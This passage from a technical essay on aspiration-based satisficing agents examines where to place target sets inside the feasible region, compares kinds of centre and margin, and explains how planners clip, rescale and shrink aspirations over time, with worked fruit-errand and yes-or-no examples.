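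The sets' size matters as well as their position. Suppose the aspiration is the interval from 7 to 9, the free action can yield 2 to 6, and the counteracting action can yield 10 to 14.

- With full-sized action-aspirations, 4 to 6 and 10 to 12, the mixture is exactly as wide as the original interval and has to match it. The largest possible *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5.
- If the planner halves them to 5 to 6 and 10 to 11, there is room to spare, and *p*<sub>0</sub> can be 0.6.
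- If it reduces them to the single points 6 and 10, *p*<sub>0</sub> can be 0.75.

Smaller action-aspirations give the agent more freedom now but less later. The planner's rules for passing on aspirations determine how quickly the agent uses up this freedom.

A logistics example shows how a target's position affects the freedom it leaves. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) considers a terminal with four departure bays. Each bay gives access to certain routes, and each route has a total for each of two metrics. Together, the routes' totals span a square with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The last two columns of the table give the highest probability with which a policy can choose each bay and still hit the target.

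| Bay | Totals of its routes | Target (0, 0) | Target (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 2), (2, 2) | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | (0, 0), (0, 2) | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | (2, 0), (2, 2) | 0 | 1/2 |

The corner target rules out two of the bays completely. With the central target, any bay can be the first action, and using bay 1 alone is enough to reach the target.

Yang asks which bays a dispatcher should reserve before learning how much weight each metric will get. A selection preserves the best possible score for all weights if and only if it gives access to every corner. In the example, a maximizer that doesn't yet know its weights needs at least two bays, and either bays 1 and 2 or bays 3 and 4 are enough. An agent that only wants to reach the centre needs one.

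### Slack for correction

An agent with an interior target may also still be able to reach it when something goes wrong. If bays 2 and 4 close, no route leads to (2, 2), but an agent with the target (1, 1) can use bay 1.

Bad luck has a similar effect. Suppose an agent has 20 opportunities to add 1 to its total, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. The highest possible expected total is 18, which the agent reaches by always trying. If its first three attempts fail, its highest possible expected total falls to 0.9 × 17 = 15.3. It cannot make up the loss, because it was already going to use every remaining opportunity. The policy still averages 18 over all runs, since luckier runs compensate, but only about 29% of runs end with exactly 18 successes.

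An agent with a target of 9 is in a much better position, because after three failures it needs ten more attempts on average and has 17 left. An agent that keeps trying until it has nine successes and then stops will miss the target only if fewer than nine of its 20 attempts succeed, which happens about once in 17 million runs. Its expected total is less than a ten-millionth below 9, so even a very narrow aspiration interval around 9 would include it.

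This matters most for tasks that happen only once. A target inside the region makes such corrections possible but doesn't require them. A secondary criterion, such as low variance, can encourage them.

However, this slack can run out. After ten failures in a row, the agent with a target of 9 must use all ten remaining opportunities to expect a total of 9, and from then on it behaves like a maximizer. After an eleventh failure, it can no longer meet the target.

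## Where inside the region should the set sit, and what does moving inward cost?

An agent has more freedom, and more room to recover from bad luck, if its target is well inside the feasible region. The middle of the region isn't necessarily the best target, though, because its location depends only on what the agent can do, not on what the user wants. So there are two separate decisions: which expected totals are acceptable, and how far from the boundary the agent should stay among those.

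### Why not aim for the middle?

Suppose a system that controls the climate could set the global mean temperature anywhere from 10 degrees below its pre-industrial level to 30 degrees above it. The midpoint is 10 degrees of warming, which would be catastrophic. A user who wants a near-pre-industrial climate has to say so, for example by asking for zero to two degrees of warming. That range is already well inside the feasible interval, so it doesn't need to move.

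The midpoint also changes with the agent's abilities. If the agent discovered a way to heat the planet by another 20 degrees, the midpoint would rise from 10 to 20 degrees, even though nobody's wishes had changed. A fixed target doesn't move when the agent gains new actions. If it was in the interior, it also stays there, because the agent can ignore the new actions and so the feasible region never shrinks.

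The middle of the fruit errand's quadrilateral is no more attractive. At its centre of mass, about 11.6 pieces cost 22.22 euros, which is almost four times the discount market's price per piece.

Suppose a user accepts ten pieces for at most 10 euros. The cheapest feasible bill for ten pieces is 5 euros, so any bill from 5 to 10 euros is both feasible and acceptable. If the planner chooses the bill in this range that is farthest from the feasible region's boundary, the robot will aim to spend all 10 euros, because the nearest side of the region is the one where everything comes from the discount market. That target is at the user's limit, so the bill will be too high if prices turn out slightly higher than the planner thought. A target of 7.50 euros leaves a margin of 2.50 euros on both sides.

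Sometimes there is no room to move the set inward. If the user will pay at most 5 euros for the ten pieces, the only acceptable total is on the boundary, so the user has to relax the demand or accept a boundary policy.

### Four kinds of centre

A designer may still want a central point, either of the feasible region or of the part of it that the user accepts. There are several candidates:

- The vertex average is the mean of the corners.
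- The centroid is the mean of all the points in the set, or its centre of mass if it has uniform density.
- The Chebyshev centre is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set.
- The analytic centre is the point that maximizes the product of the slacks in the inequalities that describe the set. The slack in *a* · *x* ≤ *b* is *b* − *a* · *x*, which is zero on that side of the set and positive inside.

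The table shows where these centres are in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) from the three-day example, and in the quadrilateral from the fruit errand.

| Centre | Triangle | Fruit errand |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex average | (1, 1) | 11.0 pieces, 22.5 euros |
| Centroid | (1, 1) | 11.6 pieces, 22.2 euros |
| Analytic centre | (1, 1) | 12.6 pieces, 21.5 euros |
| Chebyshev centre | (0.88, 0.88) | 11.1 pieces, 15.5 euros |

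The vertex average depends on how many corners lie in each part of the set. Cutting a tiny piece off the triangle at (3, 0) replaces one corner with two, which moves the vertex average from (1, 1) to about (1.5, 0.75) but hardly moves the centroid.

Boyd and Vandenberghe point out in *Geometric problems* that two lists of inequalities can describe the same set but have different analytic centres. If a user states the limit *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 3 twice, its slack counts twice in the product, and the analytic centre of the triangle moves from (1, 1) to (0.75, 0.75).

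The Chebyshev centre depends on the units. Boyd warns in his lecture slides *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods* that it is "sensitive to scaling". If we measure the triangle's second metric in units ten times smaller, the corner (0, 3) becomes (0, 30). The largest circle in the new triangle has its centre at about (1.43, 1.43), which is (1.43, 0.14) in the old units. As we make the units smaller still, the centre approaches (1.5, 0), which is on the boundary, even though the rule is meant to keep the target as far from the boundary as possible. In the fruit errand, counting cents instead of euros lowers the bill at the Chebyshev centre from about 15.50 to 10 euros.

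This happens because a ball is equally wide in every direction, so its size implies an exchange rate between the metrics. The rate is one piece of fruit to one euro in one case and one piece to one cent in the other, and the user never agreed to either.

The centroid has none of these problems. Boyd also states that a flat cut through the centroid of any convex set, in any number of dimensions, leaves at most 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the volume on either side. So whatever weights we choose for a weighted sum, at least about 37% of the feasible totals (by volume) score at least as high as the centroid, and at least about 37% score no higher.

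But the centroid is generally the hardest of the four to compute. Boyd describes search methods that repeatedly test a central point and discard part of the remaining set, and he notes that finding the centroid is much harder than the original search problem. A compromise is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set. Convex optimization can find this centre, and it doesn't depend on the units because an ellipsoid, unlike a ball, can stretch when they change.

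The centroid of a simplex is easy to compute because it is the average of the corners. But with many metrics, it is not very deep inside. With *d* metrics, the centroid is only 1/(*d* + 1) of the way from each side to the opposite corner, which is a third of the way with two metrics and a tenth with nine.

Dima and colleagues use the centre of the aspiration set as an anchor, a fixed point their planner needs when it passes the set on to the next step. They take the average of the vertices and remark that any other standard centre would also work. This anchor doesn't pull the aspiration towards the middle of the feasible region. However, when the planner fits the aspiration to the freely chosen action, it shifts the set towards the centre of that action's reference simplex, but only as far as necessary.

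The choice of anchor affects how much the method depends on units, though. Dima and colleagues say that changes of units, and affine transformations in general, leave their method unaffected with two exceptions: a group of secondary criteria such as total variance, and the search for reference policies, which relies on angles. If the user switches from euros to cents, the search may find different policies and build a different simplex around the same point. Using the Chebyshev centre as the anchor would add a third exception.

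### Keeping a fixed distance

The most direct way to build in a margin is to cut a strip off every side of the region. The method follows from the linear program for the Chebyshev centre, which Skaf (2005) implements in a short piece of code. Each inequality *a* · *x* ≤ *b* becomes

*a* · *x* + *r*‖*a*‖ ≤ *b*,

where ‖*a*‖ is the length of the vector *a*. A point in the region satisfies the new inequality exactly when it is at least a distance *r* from that side. Skaf's program looks for the largest possible *r*. A designer can instead fix *r* in advance and require the aspiration set to lie within whatever remains.

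In the triangle, a margin of 0.3 leaves the points with *x*₁ ≥ 0.3, *x*₂ ≥ 0.3 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 2.58. They form a smaller triangle with 43% of the original area. The largest possible margin, 0.88, leaves only the Chebyshev centre. If *R* is the largest possible margin in a *d*-dimensional simplex, a margin of *r* leaves a fraction (1 − *r*/*R*)<sup>*d*</sup> of its volume. With eight metrics, a margin of a tenth of the maximum reduces the volume to 43%.

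Engineers use the same idea in several fields. In robust control, a planner tightens the system's limits by the most that disturbances could push it off course, so that the real system stays within the original limits. In constrained Markov decision processes, where an agent maximizes a reward while keeping certain expected costs below a limit, a similar precaution can guard against errors in the model. In design centering, engineers pick component values near the middle of the acceptable range so that small manufacturing errors don't ruin the product.

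These margins protect against errors but don't prevent maximization. A controller with tightened limits usually still looks for the best solution within them, and often finds it on the edge of the tightened region. An aspiration-based agent would do much the same if the designer shrank the region and then told it to maximize within what was left. The margin has its intended effect only if the user is content with any total in the aspiration set.

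A fixed distance has the same problem with units as the Chebyshev centre. One solution is to choose a separate margin for each side, in units that make sense for that side, such as 50 cents on the bill. Another is to shrink the whole region towards a centre *c*. Each feasible total *v* then becomes

*c* + (1 − *m*)(*v* − *c*),

where *m* is a fraction such as 0.05. If *c* is the centroid, the result doesn't depend on the units.

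Separate margins also let us omit the margin on sides that shouldn't have one. Suppose one metric is the probability that the robot starts a fire, and the robot can avoid fires altogether. The feasible region then has a side where this probability is zero, and a margin of 0.01 on that side would force the robot to start a fire in at least one run out of a hundred. If either side needs a margin, it is the one where fires are most likely, but the user's own limit on fire risk already keeps the set away from it.

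### Moderate reference policies

A designer can also keep the region as it is and change the reference policies. These don't have to be extreme, because the planner's guarantee holds for any *d* + 1 memoryless policies, provided that the simplex they span isn't flat and overlaps the aspiration set. The SatisfIA project suggests that, with a single metric, two more moderate policies could replace the minimizer and the maximizer.

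In the 20-step yes-or-no task, the minimizer and the maximizer give the planner an interval from 0 to 20. If the reference policies instead choose yes with probability 0.1 and 0.9 at every step, the interval runs from 2 to 18. When five steps remain, it runs from 0.5 to 4.5 instead of from 0 to 5.

The moderate policies therefore provide a margin throughout the task, proportional to the number of steps left. If the designer only moves the initial aspiration away from the boundary, later aspirations can still reach it. For example, the planner may have to shift an aspiration to the end of an action's interval to make it fit. With the extreme reference policies, this commits the agent to maximizing or minimizing for the rest of the task, while the moderate ones still leave it a choice.

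The agent may still use this choice to do something extreme. With a target of 18, it can choose yes 17 times in a row before the moderate interval stops it from choosing yes with certainty. Moderate reference policies limit the totals the agent may aim for, but they don't rule out any individual action.

With several metrics, we could make each reference policy more moderate by mixing it with some central policy. If the agent picks the central policy at the start with probability *m* and the original reference policy otherwise, the expected total moves a fraction *m* of the way towards the central policy's total. The agent would have to remember its pick, which the planner doesn't allow in a reference policy, but an equivalent memoryless policy has the same expected total from the start. The new simplex in the starting state is then a copy of the old one, scaled by a factor of 1 − *m*. In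 later states the shape may be different, because the memoryless policy's actions can't depend on which policy would have been picked.

Moving the set inward makes the planner reject some tasks it could have carried out. In the yes-or-no example, a target of 19 is feasible but lies outside the interval from 2 to 18. A user who needs 19 would have to choose less moderate reference policies.

### How large should the margin be?

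Neither Dima and colleagues nor the SatisfIA project's posts on the basic algorithm give a rule for the size of the margin. In robust control, the size follows from a bound on the disturbances. An aspiration-based agent can use the same reasoning to guard against errors in its estimate of the feasible region. If each side of the true region is at most a distance *δ* further in than estimated, a margin of *δ* ensures that the target is feasible.

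A margin of that size may give the agent little freedom. In the 21-step version of the yes-or-no task, a target a tenth of the way from the boundary to the middle could have plenty of margin for an accurate model, but it leaves less than one part in 10<sup>17</sup> of the freedom available at the middle, measured by volume.

We can also decide how much freedom we want in a single step and calculate the margin from that. In the earlier example, where the preferred action yields at most 6 and another always yields 10, the preferred action's probability is at most (10 − *E*)/4 for a target *E* between 6 and 10. To allow a probability of at least *q*, the target can be no higher than 10 − 4*q*. The margin below 10 must therefore be at least 1 for a probability of a quarter and at least 2 for a half.

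This calculation requires the designer to know which action is preferable and what it can yield. The result applies to only one step and will be different in the next. But the calculation bases the margin on something the designer cares about, unlike a round number such as 5%.

### Satisficing and the upper boundary

With a satisficing instruction such as "at least 12 pieces", the aspiration set reaches the boundary, because the maximum still counts as a success.

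Dima and colleagues observe that an agent with such an aspiration can move off the boundary later in the task. Suppose a market has 20 pieces of fruit on half of all days and 10 on the rest, and the robot finds out which when it arrives. It can buy any amount of the stock. Before it leaves home, its feasible interval runs from 0 to 15 (the average of the two maxima), so "at least 12" means 12 to 15.

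The midpoint of the planner's aspiration, 13.5, is 90% of the way up the feasible interval. At the market, the planner places the new midpoint 90% of the way up the new interval. It keeps the aspiration's width at 3 if that fits and shrinks it otherwise.

| Stock at the market | New midpoint | New aspiration | Includes the maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pieces | 18 | 16.5 to 19.5 | no |
| 10 pieces | 9 | 8 to 10 | yes |

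On a good day, the robot is no longer allowed to buy everything, because the feasible interval has become wider, from 15 to 20, while the aspiration has kept its width. On a bad day, the feasible interval is narrower, so the aspiration has to shrink, and it still touches the maximum. The expected number of pieces, averaged over the two kinds of day, is between 12.25 and 14.75, which is within the original range.

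The effect comes from how the planner passes on aspirations. If it instead rescaled both ends of the aspiration in proportion to the feasible interval, the robot would aim for 16 to 20 pieces on a good day and 8 to 10 on a bad one, and both ranges include the maximum. Dima and colleagues mention this alternative as a way to imitate a quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from the best few per cent of its options. The rescaling works only with a single metric.

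A designer shouldn't rely on the aspiration drifting away from the maximum, because in this example it moves off the boundary by half a piece, and only on good days. If the user doesn't need the maximum, it is simpler to lower the upper end at the start and ask for 12 to 14 pieces.

Goals about probabilities often have the same form. A user who asks for a success probability of at least 0.95 would presumably be even happier with 0.97, if that is the best the agent can do. Moving the target inward by lowering its upper end from 0.97 to 0.96 would make the task fail more often.

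### What an interior target gives up

If more of every metric is better, any interior total *x* is dominated, or Pareto-inefficient, because some other policy achieves a little more of every metric at once. Recommending *x* to someone who wants more of everything therefore seems wasteful.

Operations researchers have long made this objection to goal programming, in which a decision-maker sets a target for each objective and a computer searches for the solution that comes closest to the targets. If all the targets are achievable, the computer stops at a solution that meets them, even if another solution would do better on every objective.

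The reference-point method avoids this. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, shows that any desirable point, attainable or not, can replace weights. The computer turns the point into a scoring function whose best solutions are always Pareto-efficient. Wierzbicki's later survey, *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, traces the approach to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna and describes it as a generalization of goal programming.

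A simple scoring function of this kind is the smallest surplus over the reference point *q*. With two metrics, the computer maximizes

min(*x*₁ − *q*₁, *x*₂ − *q*₂),

and usually adds a small multiple of the sum of the metrics to break ties. In the three-day triangle, goal programming with the target (1, 1) is satisfied with (1, 1). The reference-point method raises both metrics together until it reaches the boundary at (1.5, 1.5), which is 50% more of each. If the decision-maker asks for the unattainable (3, 3), the method lowers both metrics together and ends up at (1.5, 1.5) again. *A new achievement scalarizing function based on parameterization in multiobjective optimization* (2012) describes these two cases in terms of distance: the function minimizes the distance from the reference point to the feasible region if the point is out of reach, and maximizes it otherwise. The method thus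 pushes the solution outwards from any target inside the region, exactly where an aspiration-based agent would stay put.

In the fruit errand, suppose the target is ten pieces for ten euros, and the user prefers more fruit and a smaller bill. If the scoring function weights a piece of fruit and a euro equally, the reference-point method selects about 13.3 pieces for 6.67 euros. The robot can achieve this by going to the discount market with probability 2/3 and staying at home otherwise. Compared with this strategy, a robot that stays at ten pieces for ten euros gets over three fewer pieces of fruit and spends over three euros more on average.

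We can also calculate the cost of a margin in general. Suppose we shrink the region towards a centre *c* by a fraction *m*. For any weights *w*, the best remaining score is

*M* − *m*(*M* − *w* · *c*),

where *M* is the best score in the full region. The cost is therefore a fraction *m* of the gap between the best score and the score of the centre. Take a user for whom a piece of fruit is worth two euros. The discount crate is worth 40 − 10 = 30 euros to this user, and the centroid only about 0.89, because the bill there almost cancels out the value of the fruit. A margin of 5% therefore costs 5% of 29.11, or about 1.46 euros.

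The return a user gives up rises in proportion to the margin, but the volume of available policies barely grows at first. In the 21-step yes-or-no task, a user who wants as many yeses as possible would have to give up about 45% of them before the agent had three quarters of the freedom it has in the middle of the region. However, the chance of taking a preferred action in a single step rises in proportion to the margin. Whether a small margin is worth the lost return therefore depends on which kind of freedom the designer needs.

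Moving inward is not necessarily wasteful, because more of a metric is not always better. For example, if the user wants global mean temperature to rise by one degree and the agent delivers one degree, neither a rise of two degrees nor a rise of zero dominates that outcome. Likewise, if the household eats ten pieces of fruit a week and the rest goes mouldy, the reference-point method's extra 3.3 pieces are no improvement.

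This reply is convincing for temperature, but it doesn't work for every metric. Almost everybody would rather spend less, other things being equal, and there seems to be no reason to turn down a higher chance of success. A user who wants exactly ten pieces as cheaply as possible wants to pay 5 euros, which is on the boundary. A robot that aims for 7.50 instead wastes 2.50 euros, at least if only fruit and money matter. The margin can be worth the extra money only because of something the two metrics leave out, such as errors in the planner's estimates or side effects of the cheapest plan.

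In the reference-point method, the computer proposes an efficient solution, and the decision-maker reviews it and changes the reference point if something seems wrong. This gives a person a chance to notice a bizarre plan before anyone acts on it. An agent that carries out its own plan may not give anyone that chance, which weakens the case for always going to the efficient boundary, even if all the metrics are genuine goods.

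## How should the set shrink and move as outcomes arrive?

The user places the aspiration set once, at the start. After each step, the agent has received part of the total return and the feasible region for the rest of the task has changed, so the agent needs a new aspiration set for the remaining return. The rule that produces these later sets matters as much as the original placement, because it can move a target from the middle of the feasible region to its edge in a single step.

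### What every rule must do

In the general scheme of Dima and colleagues, the agent updates its aspiration twice in each time step. In state *s*, it holds a state-aspiration ℰ, from which it derives an action-aspiration ℰ<sub>*a*</sub> for each action *a* it might take. After it acts and the environment moves to a successor state *s′*, the agent turns the action-aspiration into a new state-aspiration ℰ<sub>*s′*</sub>.

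Both times, the new sets have to be feasible: ℰ<sub>*a*</sub> must lie within the feasible region of the action, and ℰ<sub>*s′*</sub> within that of the successor state. They also have to average back into the old set:

∑<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a*) ℰ<sub>*a*</sub> ⊆ ℰ,

∑<sub>*s′*</sub> *P*(*s′*) (*f*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + ℰ<sub>*s′*</sub>) ⊆ ℰ<sub>*a*</sub>.

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, and *P*(*s′*) is the probability that *s′* follows. An average of sets contains every point we can get by picking one point from each set and averaging them, so the condition holds whichever points the agent ends up aiming for. The agent can choose the probabilities of its actions. After an action, it can adjust only the sets, because the environment fixes the probabilities of the successor states.

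These two requirements are enough to guarantee success. When the task ends, the only feasible future total is zero, so the agent meets its last aspiration automatically. One step earlier, suppose the agent fulfils its aspiration in every state that may follow an action. Its expected total after that action is then an average of points from those states' aspiration sets, so it lies in ℰ<sub>*a*</sub>. The same reasoning applies to the choice of action, and we can repeat it back to the start.

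Neither requirement keeps the agent away from the boundary. In the 20-step yes-or-no task, an agent with a target of 10 could choose its first answer by coin toss, then aim for 20 after a yes and 0 after a no. Both targets are feasible and they average to 10, but the agent either maximizes or minimizes from its first action onwards.

### Subtracting what has arrived

The simplest rule is to subtract what the agent has just received from its target. If an agent wants ten apples and picks three, its new target is seven. The internship report *aspiration based q learning* calls this a hard update. The amount received plus the new target always equals the old target, so the old target is also met on average, provided the new target is feasible, which it may not be.

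The report gives an example in which an agent with a target of 10 receives either 15 or 1 from its first action, with equal probability. After receiving 15, it would need −5 more to reach 10, which is impossible, so it finishes with 15. After receiving 1, it collects 9 more and finishes with 10. Its average total is 12.5. To average 10, it would have to finish with 5 after receiving 1. A correct rule may therefore make the agent fall short on purpose in one case to offset an unavoidable overshoot in another.

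### Clipping and rescaling

For a single metric, the SatisfIA project's basic algorithm clips the target when it considers an action and rescales it after the action. Clipping moves a target outside the action's feasible interval to the nearer end and leaves any other target unchanged. Rescaling places the new target as far up the next state's interval as the action's target was up the action's interval. The action's interval is the average of the possible next states' intervals, after adding to each the change in the metric on the way to that state. Targets a quarter of the way up all of those intervals therefore average to a target a quarter of the way up the action's interval.

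The apple-market errand, with its target of 2.5 apples, shows both parts of the rule at work.

| Action | Feasible expected totals | Clipped target |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |

If the robot stays at home with probability 1/6 and walks with probability 5/6, its target is always 3 when it reaches the market, the least it can buy there.

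If the robot takes the bus, the target stays at 2.5, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. At the market, the interval runs from 3 to 6, so rescaling gives a target of 3.75. If the bus arrives too late, which happens a third of the time, the only feasible target is 0. The average target is therefore still 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5. To meet the target of 3.75 on average, the robot can buy one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4.

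The robot that walks has no such choice, and neither does any agent whose target is clipped to the end of an interval. Rescaling maps the lower end of the action's interval to the lower end of the next state's interval. The robot's actions in that state can average to the lowest feasible total only if each of them has that total, so the robot has to minimize. Its next target is again at the lower end, and this repeats until the task ends. An action whose whole interval lies above the target therefore makes the agent minimize from then on, and an action whose whole interval lies below it makes the agent maximize.

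The original target of 2.5 was far from both ends, about 42% of the way from 0 to 6. To stay away from the ends, a robot should prefer actions whose intervals contain the target. With a target of 3.5, for example, both walking and taking the bus qualify, and the robot could choose between them with any probabilities. It would then aim for 3.5 apples at the market if it had walked and 5.25 if it had taken the bus.

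But the bus also makes the outcome less predictable. The robot ends up without apples in a third of all runs, compared with a sixth if it stays at home or walks, and the variance of its total is 4.25 instead of 1.25.

Subtraction would fail here even with clipping. The robot has no apples yet when it gets off the bus, so its target would still be 2.5 whether or not the market was open. That target isn't feasible in either case, and clipping it to the nearest feasible targets, 3 and 0, gives an average of only 2. The problem doesn't arise in a deterministic environment, because each action has only one possible successor, and rescaling then gives exactly the same result as subtraction.

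### The price of never reaching the end

Clipping is the part of the rule that sends targets to the ends of intervals, so an obvious remedy is to rescale when choosing an action as well. Every target then keeps the same relative position for the whole task, so one that starts halfway up the first interval is halfway up every later one.

The SatisfIA project rejects this because it makes the total needlessly variable, even in a simple environment. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one apple in total. On the first day, its feasible interval runs from 0 to 2, with the target in the middle. If it buys nothing, the interval becomes 0 to 1 and the rescaled target is 0.5. If it buys an apple, the interval becomes 1 to 2 and the rescaled target is 1.5. The agent tosses a coin to decide whether to buy, so that the target still averages 1. On the second day, it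 wants half an apple more in either case, so it tosses the coin again. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

With clipping, the agent always gets exactly one apple. The target of 1 lies in the interval of both actions, so the agent may take either on the first day. If it buys nothing, it has to buy an apple on the second day, and if it buys one, it has to buy nothing on the second day. This makes it a maximizer or a minimizer on the second day, but that hardly seems dangerous. The agent that rescales never has an extreme target until the task is over, yet half the time it finishes with the smallest or largest possible total.

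The same thing happens over 20 days with a starting target of 10. An agent that always rescales says yes or no with equal probability every day and gets exactly 10 in only about 18% of runs, while an agent that clips gets 10 in every run.

An earlier idea in *aspiration based q learning* was to make relative position the goal. The designer chooses a share *λ*, and in every state the agent aims for the value that lies a fraction *λ* of the way from its worst action's value to its best action's. The agent doesn't fully maximize if *λ* is below 1, but the designer generally can't predict what total a given *λ* will produce. In one small example the expected total is 20*λ*², so a share of one half yields 5, which is only a quarter of the maximum.

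### Shifting and shrinking with several metrics

With several metrics, an aspiration set can extend outside the next state's feasible region in many directions, and its shape matters as well as its position. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, an early sketch from the SatisfIA project, proposes extending rescaling with a linear map that sends each corner of an action's reference simplex to the matching corner of the next state's simplex. Applying this map to the whole aspiration set gives the set for the next state.

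Dima and colleagues point out that this works for a single point, but the average of a larger set's images is generally bigger than the original set. Suppose two successor states are equally likely. The map to one turns the set 45 degrees clockwise and enlarges it by a factor of √2, and the map to the other does the same anticlockwise. The two images of any one point average to the original point. But a square becomes a diamond of twice the area in both states. If the agent aims for the right-hand tip of the diamond in both, the average of its two targets lies outside the original square.

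Dima and colleagues therefore map only one point and move the rest of the set without turning or stretching it. After an action, the planner proceeds as follows:

1. It takes an anchor point in the action-aspiration, namely the average of its corners.
2. It carries this anchor to the next state's simplex by keeping the mixing weights and swapping the corners.
3. It places a copy of the action-aspiration around the new anchor.
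4. If the copy sticks out of the simplex, the planner shrinks it towards the anchor by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that makes it fit.

The copies' anchors average to the original anchor, and no copy is larger than the original set, so the average of the copies stays within that set. Each copy depends only on its own state, so the planner can wait until the next state occurs and compute only that state's copy.

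This half of the step handles the anchor the same way rescaling handles a target. It keeps the anchor's mixing weights fixed, so an anchor inside one simplex stays inside the next.

Choosing an action moves the set more. In the three-day task, where A adds (1, 0), B adds (0, 1) and C adds nothing, suppose the reference policies are the three that repeat one action every day, and the state-aspiration is the square from 0.5 to 1.5 in both metrics. After A, the first metric can't end up below 1, and the reference simplex is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 2). The left half of the square is outside this triangle.

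Suppose A is the planner's free candidate, the action it may pick by any criterion. The planner starts with the square centred at (1, 1) and shifts it towards the centre of A's triangle, two units to the right for every unit down. (For a counteracting candidate, it would shift towards a corner of the current state's simplex.) It then finds the largest shrinking factor at which the square fits inside the triangle somewhere along this line. The full-size square never fits, because its upper right corner crosses the long side of the triangle before its left edge gets inside. The largest factor that works is 0.8. The planner takes the shortest shift that works for this factor, which moves the centre to (1.4, 0.8). The action-aspiration is the square from 1 to 1.8 in the first metric and from 0.4 to 1.2 in the second.

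The shortest shift resembles clipping, since a set that doesn't already fit moves only until it is inside and so ends up touching the boundary. But as long as the set has some width, its centre stays a little way inside, whereas a single point would end up on the boundary. In the apple market, if the robot walks, a target of 2.5 becomes 3, but an aspiration of 2 to 3 becomes 3 to 4, so the robot doesn't have to buy the minimum at the market.

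### Cutting off the overhang

Shrinking a whole square because one corner lies outside the simplex seems wasteful. In a supplement to the paper, Dima and colleagues describe a clipping variant for several metrics, which keeps the set at full size and cuts off any part outside the simplex. When the planner chooses an action, it first shifts the set further than before, until the set's trailing edge enters the action's simplex or the set's centre is about to leave it on the far side.

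In the three-day task, this puts the centre at (1.5, 0.75). The set then loses only a small triangle at its upper right corner and keeps 97% of its area, compared with 64% under shrinking.

The disadvantage is that the square now has five corners. With *d* metrics, each cut can add as many as *d* + 1 sides, and the number of corners may grow very quickly, so Dima and colleagues expect this variant to be slower, although they haven't analysed it formally. Shrinking instead preserves the shape, so an aspiration set that starts as a simplex stays one. For a given numerical precision, the time needed to compute an action then grows in proportion to the number of actions and the fourth power of *d*.

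As with a single metric, larger action-aspirations leave the agent less freedom in the current step. The table shows how often the agent can take A on the first day if it balances A with B and C.

| How the planner fits the sets | Area of A's set, compared with the original | Highest probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 97% | 40% |
| Shrinking as little as possible | 64% | 56% |
| Shrinking to half the width | 25% | 100% |

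At half the width, A's set runs from 1 to 1.5 in the first metric and from 0.625 to 1.125 in the second. It lies entirely within the original square, so the agent doesn't need B or C to balance it.

If a safety criterion favours A, the agent can follow it fully today only by giving up three quarters of the area it could have used tomorrow. A large set is worth keeping if the important decisions come late in the task, and a small one is better if they come early. A designer who doesn't know when they will come might want to spread the loss evenly.

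### A schedule for shrinking

Dima and colleagues suggest such a schedule. They set an upper limit on the shrinking factor at each step, and with *T* steps left and *d* metrics it is

*r*<sub>max</sub> = (1 − 1/*T*)<sup>1/*d*</sup>.

We can derive this formula from the aim of losing the same volume at every step. If the volume is to be proportional to the number of steps left, then with *T* steps left, the next step must multiply it by (*T* − 1)/*T* = 1 − 1/*T*. Scaling a *d*-dimensional set by a factor *r* multiplies its volume by *r*<sup>*d*</sup>, so *r*<sup>*d*</sup> = 1 − 1/*T* and therefore *r* = (1 − 1/*T*)<sup>1/*d*</sup>.

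Over ten steps, the remaining volume is 9/10 of the original after the first step, 9/10 × 8/9 = 8/10 after the second, and so on. Each step removes a tenth of the original volume. For two metrics, some of the factors are:

| Steps left | Largest shrinking factor | Area after the step, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.949 | 90% |
| 9 | 0.943 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.894 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.707 | 10% |
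| 1 | 0 | 0% |

With one step left the factor is zero, and the set becomes a point.

The formula gives only an upper limit, and the set shrinks below it if needed to fit. On the first day of the three-day task, the limit is about 0.82, which doesn't affect A, whose set has to shrink to 0.8 anyway.

The schedule reduces the set's volume by the same amount at each step, but with more than one metric, its width shrinks unevenly. Just before the last of ten steps, the set has a tenth of its original volume. Its width is then 10% of the original with one metric, 32% with two, and 75% with eight.

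The shrinking schedule affects the set's distance from the boundary. If every step offers the same changes, the feasible region's width is proportional to the time left. With one metric, the aspiration set and the region shrink at the same rate. With two metrics over ten steps, the region falls to 1% of its original area by the last step, while the schedule would leave the set with 10% of its own. A set that covered a tenth of the region at the start would then have to fill all of it, so in practice it will press against the boundary and shrink faster than the schedule requires. A limit of 1 − 1/*T*, without the root, would keep the set's share of the region constant but use up more of the freedom early on.

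### Drift

To compare aspirations from different steps, we have to add what the agent has already received to its current aspiration. The result is the set of totals the agent is now aiming for. This set can move away from the original aspiration set, and this movement is called drift.

Part of the drift comes from the agent's own choices. If the planner has shrunk the sets as little as possible and the agent in the three-day task takes A, the agent may end up with 1.8 in the first metric, although the original limit was 1.5. The runs in which it takes B or C compensate for this on average. If the planner halves the width, there is no drift on the first day, because A's set lies within the original square. Smaller sets need smaller shifts, so a shrinking schedule can help limit drift.

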